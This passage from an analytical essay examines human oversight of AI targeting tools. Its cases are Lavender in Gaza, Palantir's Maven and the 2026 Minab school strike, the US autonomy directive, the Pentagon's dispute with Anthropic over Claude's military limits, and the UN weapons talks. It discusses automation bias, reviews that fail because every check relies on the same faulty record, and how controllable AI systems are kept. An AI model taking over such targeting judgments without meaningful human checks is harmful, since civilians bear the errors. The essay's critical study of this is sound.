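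With a list that long, refusing one name barely reduces the number of strikes. An officer called C. said that if an attack fell through, "you immediately move on to the next target", because another 36,000 were waiting. Woodcock and Rehak argue that this use of software leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. The IDF responds that commanders weigh each strike separately, but a case-by-case review cannot correct a threshold that is too low for the whole list.

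### What a real review would contain

Extra time would have helped only if the reviewer had evidence to check. To catch the mistake B. thought most common, the reviewer needed evidence from outside the phone's own history of who was currently using it. He also needed the reasons behind the score, so that he could recognise a civil defence worker whose calls resembled a militant's.

Some facts go out of date between approval and attack. One officer recalled knowing that a target was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. The man had moved by then, and two other families with children were in the building. Catching this would have required a new check, shortly before the strike, of who was in the building.

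Someone also has to be able to act on a pattern of errors. If reviewers keep finding policemen on the list, they need a commander who will raise the threshold or suspend the list, even when the air force is short of targets.

Such a commander would need to know whom the strikes had killed. The officers said that for junior suspects the army dropped its usual checks after a strike and often did not learn whether the target had died. The IDF says it assesses the aftermath and has reviewed hundreds of incidents. If the officers are right, the army had little way of noticing that its 90% figure was out of date, even as it moved the threshold and people in Gaza fled their homes and swapped phones.

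## Maven and the Minab school strike

A reviewer who checks a target against the same faulty record the software used will approve the mistake, even with far more time than Lavender's reviewers had in Gaza. Press accounts of an unreleased Pentagon inquiry suggest that something like this happened before the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war on Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

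### From sensor data to a target list

American forces chose targets in that war with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the US software company Palantir. The system came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up targeting by automating the analysis of drone footage and other intelligence. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the London-based casualty-monitoring group Airwars, describes two main parts of Maven. Computer-vision algorithms search images and video for people, vehicles and other objects. The Smart System combines data from drones, radar, satellites and written reports on a single display.

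Maven also proposes targets. Senior officials cited by Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It also reports that Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over Claude's military use.

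Maven is a decision support system, not an autonomous weapon, because people make decisions before and after the software runs. Analysts maintain the database that records what each site is, and target developers prepare individual targets. Staff can then vet a target by checking whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, but US doctrine makes this step optional. A commander, who must distinguish military from civilian objects, decides whether to strike.

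According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first figure averages about one target every 86 seconds. This doesn't measure how long people spent reviewing each target, because many worked in parallel and planners could have prepared much of the list beforehand.

Critics of Maven have often focused on how well it recognises objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are now old, and they have little to do with Minab, where the reported error was in a written record of what the building was.

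### The morning of 28 February

The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The building had once belonged to the base, but the Iranians fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade before the strike. Some pupils were children of officers on the base, and others came from local families.

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and the sky was clear. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m., according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). When the news reached the school in Minab, staff decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. State media announced at 10.15 that schools were closing. Many bereaved parents later said the strike came half an hour or less after they first heard of the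 closure.

Airwars (2026) collected accounts that put the first missile at 11.16 or 11.20. A second followed soon afterwards, less than a minute later according to one teacher. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes on the school, while Airwars counts at least two. Satellite images analysed by the Associated Press show damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

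The death toll took months to settle. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations gave the highest figure, which appears in The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). The UN's fact-finding mission gave a lower one, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The remaining figures come from the Associated Press and Airwars.

| Who gave the figure | When | People killed |
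|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, as relayed by a resident | 28 February | At least 108, probably an undercount |
| Iranian state media | Following days | About 150, then 168 |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN | March | At least 175 |
| The Minab prosecutor | April | 156, including 120 pupils and a foetus |
| Airwars | By July | 157 to 168, including at least 123 children |
| UN fact-finding mission | September | 157, including 123 children |

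The most reliable death toll is probably 157, because Airwars identified each victim by name from open sources. The prosecutor's count is almost the same, and it lowered Iran's earlier official toll, which a government interested only in propaganda would have had little reason to do. Many bodies were so badly damaged that relatives could recognise them only by a ring or a sock, which helps explain why early counts varied.

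### What is known, and from whom

The US government has acknowledged very little. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, and in late June, after saying he had not read the Pentagon's report, told reporters, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, went further in May, testifying that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Airwars does not treat his testimony as an official admission of civilian harm.

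Officials said more when speaking anonymously. One told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The Pentagon then gave the formal investigation to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

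According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then included it in its recommended targets for the first day. Bloomberg also reported that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

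This is the most detailed evidence that AI played a part, but it warrants some caution. The sources were close to the inquiry, but nobody outside can check their account against the document, and officials may have reasons to blame software, budget cuts or one another. Headlines have also simplified the account. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only AI in its headline, but its summary lists reliance on Palantir's system as one contributing factor, alongside outdated intelligence and reduced civilian-harm staffing.

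In September, the UN mission, a panel of independent experts on human rights in Iran, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission considered the school clearly identifiable. EconoTimes, describing the same report, names a different war crime, directing an attack against a civilian object.

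Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the US had "intentionally targeted" the school building. In the passage Anzalone quotes, the mission concluded that the US had acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessly, when it targeted the building, and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". The passage therefore describes a strike that hit the intended building, chosen by people who had not done enough to find out what it was, rather than an attack by officers who knew it was a school.

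"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof at a criminal trial. The mission also seems to have worked without American records. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. Its finding is therefore stronger evidence of what a careful attacker could have seen than of what happened inside Central Command, and it does little to settle how much Maven contributed.

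Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This conflicts less with Bloomberg's account than it may seem to, because software that receives a record labelled "IRGC facility" and recommends an IRGC facility has worked as designed. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems across the war largely performed as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Palantir's denial does not address whether the company or its customer should have built in a check on the age of the record.

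### How a school stayed in the records as a base

The Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, gives the most specific account of the database failure. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

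A US official similarly told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier, but that the discovery did not spread widely enough between agencies. It would be more accurate to say that the people choosing targets never saw the analyst's note than to describe it as an ignored warning, the term some reports use.

There were also warnings about the records in general. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

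The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told the Associated Press it was well known there that the list was out of date. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut staff at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the office responsible for updating the list, and according to Bryant the updates stopped. If the school was missing from the list, the cuts may have removed one of the few chances to add it. But the building had been a school for about a decade by then, so the cuts would not explain why earlier updates had left it out.

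Old imagery is at most a partial explanation for the strike on the school. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. An analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), originally from the Washington Post, found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Images from 2019 should therefore have shown both, and someone looking for a school could have recognized it. A reviewer who had already read that the building belonged to the IRGC may not have been looking for one.

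### When every check uses the same record

The outdated entry led to a common-source error, which can survive even careful checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list of 1,000 targets contains 30 civilian buildings. For 20 of them, the database is correct but the software has misread it. For the other ten, the database itself is wrong. An officer who carefully compares every recommendation with the database will find the software's 20 mistakes but miss the other ten, because the software and the database agree. A second or third officer making the same comparison will miss them too.

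Testing can also hide the problem. If the armed forces score the reviewers against the same database, the ten buildings count as correct approvals and the officer gets a perfect mark, although the real catch rate is two-thirds. Planting errors doesn't solve this if the testers only plant mismatches between the software and the database. To test for common-source errors, they need cases where the database record is wrong and the truth is available from another source.

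Several checks might have stopped the Minab strike. Some could have drawn on better evidence than the target database, but that evidence did not reach anyone who used it.

| Check | Evidence it could use | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's recommendation | Military records | The records described an IRGC facility |
| Analyst's note of 2019 | Visible changes at the site | It stayed in a tool with no link to the target database |
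| Later reviews of the building | Not publicly known | Nobody updated the database |
| Target vetting | The intelligence behind the target | It is unclear whether anyone began this step |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Signs of civilian use | Specialists did not assess the site |
| No-strike list | A separate record of protected sites | The list was out of date |

A person approving the strike could have looked at a recent image, searched a public map or asked for surveillance of the compound that morning, when hundreds of children were probably there. Any of these would have been a better check than another signature from someone reading the target file. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism,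 and that as early as 2017 it was hard to find people to do the work. Requiring someone to verify the intelligence achieves little if few people know how to do it.

### Would it have happened without AI?

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues instead that the strike was an ordinary intelligence failure and that early speculation about AI was wrong. Much of the evidence supports this. People left the building listed as a military site in the database, kept the 2019 note in a separate tool and cut the office that updated the no-strike list. They could have done all of this without Maven. Because the school was in an IRGC compound, any planner who trusted the record was also likely to target it, and other buildings in the compound were hit too.

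The United States has made a very similar mistake before, without using AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that analysts had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply agency, and that the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. Here too, extra checks failed because they relied on out-of-date records.

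Maven may still have made a difference. Bloomberg's sources said that it cut the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. People would not necessarily have spent those hours looking for schools, but they would have had some chance to notice one. The sources also described misplaced confidence in the system's recommendations, the same automation bias that experimenters have found in much less stressful settings. People may have taken a recommendation from Maven as independent confirmation of the database entry when it only repeated that entry.

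Even if the software adds no errors of its own, an armed force that uses AI to strike ten times as many sites should expect about ten times as many mistakes from wrong database entries, unless its checks also improve. Semafor itself notes that automation could, in the worst case, produce deadly errors at scale. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders were using such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

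Time pressure is a weaker excuse here than it was for the Patriot crews, who had to react to apparent incoming missiles. The Americans and Israelis chose the date of the attack, and the school had stood in the same place for a decade. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command either chose to skip vetting when it prepared the strikes, or vetted the target and missed a school that was visible in satellite images.

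On the evidence so far, the strike probably depended on the wrong record but not on Maven. Maven may still have made the strike more likely by helping planners work through more targets with less scrutiny. The Pentagon could clarify Maven's role by publishing whether the building was already on a target list before Maven recommended it, whether anyone vetted it, and how many of Maven's other recommendations staff rejected that day. A rejection rate near zero would make Bloomberg's account of over-reliance more believable, though it would not prove that reviewers were careless.

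Retired General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. It is almost certainly right, but it reveals little about whether the person had any evidence that could have changed the decision. Anthropic supplied the language model, Claude, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether Claude had any role in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

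### What changed, and what the software still cannot correct

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source intelligence (publicly available information such as maps) and tightened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

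These changes address the right problem. In Minab, a public map or a newer image could have contradicted the database, and software can make that comparison consistently for thousands of sites. This is better than simply asking an officer to be more careful, because a mismatch gives the officer a specific reason to stop.

But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases on its own. If an analyst sees a warning and removes a school from today's list, the old label stays in the database until somebody changes it, and the school may appear on another list. Letting the software rewrite the database would also be dangerous, because a wrong change could affect every system that reads it. Someone has to be responsible for each correction, and the military failed to arrange that in 2019.

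A comparison will also miss an error if none of the sources disagree. Maven cannot flag a conflict with a note it cannot access, so the new checks depend partly on whether engineers connect the separate intelligence tools. Public information is sparser in some places, and a newly opened school or a clinic in a private house may not appear on any map. If several sources have copied the same old label, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

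Flags also take time to investigate. If the software flagged 5% of a first-day list of 1,000 targets, analysts would have 50 cases to check. That seems manageable with weeks to prepare, but less so when commanders are asking for new targets every day. Reviewers may also start to treat the absence of a warning on the other 950 as proof that those sites are safe to attack, much as the students in Skitka's flight experiment overlooked events that their aid failed to announce. Some defence officials and outside experts still expect that wrong intelligence could lead to deadly errors despite the new software.

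### Maven's early use in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether Maven makes American attacks more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Supporters of such systems often argue that better information will reduce civilian deaths. In November 2026, Shabibi examined this claim using Maven's early history in Somalia and reported that civilian harm increased when the technology was introduced and that there was no evidence it had reduced harm.

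The US military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so Shabibi could not compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. Shabibi instead examined whether civilian harm changed after Maven arrived in Somalia. The starting date comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which reports that the algorithms arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed. The Pentagon had trained early models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, and an official who helped introduce Maven told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

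A change after December 2017 could have had causes other than Maven. The Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier that year, and the intensity of the fighting or the quality of casualty reporting may also have changed. Maven's effect is hard to separate from these without a similar campaign that did not receive Maven.

The result may also depend on how one measures harm. In an invented example, 20 strikes kill 10 civilians before the software arrives, and 60 strikes kill 24 afterwards. Civilian deaths more than double, but deaths per strike fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Someone who thinks Maven made the extra strikes possible would look at the total, while someone who thinks commanders would have ordered them anyway would look at the rate. The Somalia analysis is useful evidence against assuming that Maven reduced harm as promised, but it is weak evidence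 that Maven increased harm.

A 2019 strike in Syria shows more clearly how the software could lead to harm. During the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm, then opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still needed evidence of who was inside.

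## US policy: appropriate levels of human judgment

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main US policy on machines that use force. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It does not cover Maven, because Maven is not a weapon. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people have read it as promising that.

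### What the directive requires

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the software is. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a target the operator chose is semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it after launch.

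US policy requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for appropriate human judgment. With an autonomous weapon, all of that judgment may come before launch, and nobody has to approve the individual shots. A commander decides how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and whether doing so would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Much of the directive concerns what happens before a weapon reaches a unit. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or get more input from the operator. If machine learning changes how the system operates, it must be tested again. Operators need an interface they can readily understand, and training that covers the system's limits as well as its abilities. These sensible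 rules address several of the faults behind the Patriot shootdowns, where crews had never learned that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft.

Some weapons also need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before it enters service, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

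| Kind of system | Who picks the individual target | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | The operator | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapon sent to find and attack targets in an area | The weapon | Yes | Yes, unless waived |
| Supervised system defending a crewed ship or base from incoming missiles | The weapon, while an operator watches | Yes | No |
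| Software that recommends targets | A person, from the software's suggestions | No | No |

The directive also leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

People have often mistaken the senior review for a ban. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Gubrud (2015) quotes a Wired headline, "a human will always decide when a robot kills you". A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon also believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. As Lawfare explains, the policy neither bans nor permits any particular type of weapon, but only determines which ones need extra scrutiny.

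### Software that falls outside the rules

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, illustrates the gap for decision support systems in *The End of the Loop* with three technologies that the military tested in 2020. A ground station called TITAN combined and enriched data from various sources, Prometheus used that data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched each target with a weapon. Together they covered most of the path from raw data to a proposed strike, but the directive governed none of them because none was a weapon system. DiNapoli concludes that an American counterpart to Israel's Gospel would have no public rules of its own unless someone built it into a weapon.

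The exemption presumably exists because a person still decides whether to attack, and the law of war binds that person as usual. But this reasoning holds only if the person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The directive requires realistic testing and an understandable interface for a weapon that fires by itself, but not for software that gives a commander a thousand targets in a day.

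### Judgment or control?

American officials have consistently resisted the phrase "meaningful human control", and DiNapoli notes that a 2018 US working paper repeatedly treats control as manual control. On that reading, a rule requiring control would favour a hand-steered bomb over a more accurate self-guided one. The US prefers to ask whether a machine carries out the intentions of its commanders and operators. Judgment can even be the stricter requirement, since the operator in Article 36's fire-button example controls whether the weapon fires but exercises no judgment about it.

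The US government has also defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, battlefields and even functions of the same weapon. For example, the operator of C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, has very little time to authorise a burst of fire. A former operator told an interviewer that the job approaches the limits of human reaction time. A rule that required careful deliberation before each burst would leave the people on the base unprotected. The case for flexibility is much weaker for strikes that planners have days to prepare.

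The directive sets no minimum for "appropriate" judgment, so officials can call almost any level appropriate, and those who decide belong to the department that wants the weapon. The directive's definitions are also ambiguous. Heather Roff, whose conditions for meaningful control came up earlier, told the Future of Life Institute that "we don't really know what 'select' means here". Suppose an operator selects "armoured vehicles in this valley" as a target group, and the weapon then finds and attacks whichever vehicles it identifies as matching. The Pentagon might class the weapon as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from senior review. Gubrud objected to this exemption in the 2012 version. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that C-RAM fits more than one definition, depending on its mode.

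The directive is also internal policy, which the department can rewrite. Congress has responded by requiring the defence secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and disclose any waiver of the review. These requirements make it harder for the department to loosen the policy quietly, but they give Congress no standard for judging what it learns.

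### The update ordered in 2026

The 2023 version was still in force on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

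The memorandum never mentions human judgment, so it gives little indication of what will happen to the central rule. The new directive must respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", and AI systems must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum also rescinds a 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The rescinded guidance seems to include a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from critical steps in the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. A similar rule may survive elsewhere, possibly in the classified annex that the new memorandum calls for.

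The Pentagon is preparing to use autonomous weapons on a larger scale. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for a new command that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed two months earlier.

### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and the company refused on the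 26th.

The government went well beyond cancelling a contract. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Trump and Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work. They also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

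Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. The government replied that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. Thayer (2026) made a more limited version of the government's argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

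Anthropic's argument is about whether the technology works well enough, and the Pentagon's is about who gets to decide that, so both could be right. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass review, so "any lawful use" would include them. Anthropic was therefore asking for a stricter limit than US policy imposes. The Pentagon can fairly answer that its testing is meant to keep unreliable systems out of service. How reassuring that is depends on how rigorous the tests are and how often officials waive the review.

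Neither prohibition seems to cover Claude's reported role in Iran, where it suggested targets through Maven and people made the decisions. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare therefore had much the same gap as the directive. A supplier's contract is also a poor failsafe for any single strike, because the company does not see the evidence. But the contract can keep a model out of a whole class of weapons, and the company, unlike the department's own reviewers, does not answer to the commanders who want those weapons.

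### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and struck down one designation on 27 August, calling the government's record "slim". She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

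The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the second designation while the case continued, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic had pointed out that the department was contradicting itself by wanting the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

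On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted from three earlier cases that the court would probably grant it. Under the latest rulings, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but the government cannot enforce the wider bans.

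The June memorandum has already made the Pentagon's position general policy, whatever the full court decides. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed. Suppliers that want military business now have a strong reason not to ask for limits like Anthropic's, so limits on military AI depend more on the department's own review.

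### When a human requirement makes a bad system acceptable

A stricter directive could require a person to approve every attack, but some scholars think such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on checks that the evidence suggests people cannot perform. In his view, the promise of oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier blame the overseer when the system fails. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

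In the earlier invented example, the weaker reviewer let 45 of 50 errors through. That is better than having no reviewer, but if the armed force would have rejected the system without one, the requirement for human review contributed to those 45 errors. Whether this is a net loss depends on how many errors the older process would have made.

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price reach a similar view in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which DiNapoli draws on heavily. They criticise a "slap a human in it" approach and identify nine roles that a person might play, including correcting errors, slowing decisions down, taking the blame and keeping a job that a machine could do. If a rule requires only that a human be present, someone who is there mainly to take the blame satisfies it as well as someone who can correct mistakes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price would regulate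 the people and the machine together.

DiNapoli uses one of their examples, the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore in 2017. Ten sailors died. In its report, the Navy blamed the crew's complacency and overconfidence, and it later charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Plenty of people were in charge of the ship, but the design made it hard for them to know which of them was steering. They were using a mode in which other consoles could take over the steering on their own, and they became confused after control passed to a different station by mistake.

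### DiNapoli's proposal

DiNapoli accepts most of this criticism but still wants a rule requiring human control. He would drop the question of whether someone is in or on the loop and have the Pentagon explicitly require meaningful human control whenever it uses AI to develop, select or engage targets. This would be department policy rather than an act of Congress, but it would close the gap for systems such as Maven. He defines control as meaningful if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes".

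People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors of the whole system, and less control at one stage requires more at another. DiNapoli imagines an analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. The analyst shapes the list by writing the request. But if the developers do not understand how the platform produces its answers, because its design is opaque or they tested it badly, the analyst only appears to control the list. Requiring only the analyst's approval would not address this problem.

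DiNapoli responds to the concern that machines are becoming too fast for people to control by saying that a conductor does not have to play every instrument in the orchestra. The comparison is limited because a conductor can hear a wrong note, while a commander who sees only the software's recommendation may have no way of noticing an error.

Letting one stage compensate for another is the riskiest part of the proposal. DiNapoli argues that C-RAM can remain under meaningful control even when it fires with nobody involved, because it applies the judgment of the engineers who programmed it. Patriot also applied its engineers' judgment, and the criteria they wrote led it to classify a descending Tornado jet as a missile. The ICRC doubts that control during development can make up for having little or none when a weapon selects its targets. Supervision is also limited, because it can come too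 late. In DiNapoli's example of a drone swarm, an overseer who learns that some drones have acted against the plan can correct the rest, but can't help anyone already hit.

DiNapoli leaves the standard vague on purpose and compares it to the "reasonable person" of negligence law. Courts have worked out what a reasonable person would do over generations, case by case and mostly in public. But few targeting decisions reach a court, so the Pentagon would largely be judging its own compliance, as it does now with "appropriate". Green's demand for evidence would help. Before any targeting system enters service, including one that only makes recommendations, the department could require evidence of how many realistic errors its users catch.

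## The Geneva text on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon decide for itself what level of human judgment is appropriate. In Geneva, diplomats have spent more than ten years trying to agree on a standard for every armed force. Their drafts call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", meaning that the human role required varies with the circumstances. This wording seems as flexible as the Pentagon's, but the drafts also list practical measures, some of which would work even when nobody is watching the weapon.

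### A convention in which every state has a veto

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework treaty from 1980, with its rules set out in five protocols on subjects such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its most recent protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions.

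The convention's members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2017 they turned the informal meetings into a Group of Governmental Experts, whose reports they also adopt by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions about using them, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*.

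For 2024 to 2026 the group had a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so states could discuss the content without first deciding whether it would bind them. The mandate was the group's first to last three years, but states wanted the work finished by the end of 2025 if possible, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, kept a running draft and revised it between sessions. By March 2026 he was telling Reuters that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026).

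### The measures in the December 2025 draft

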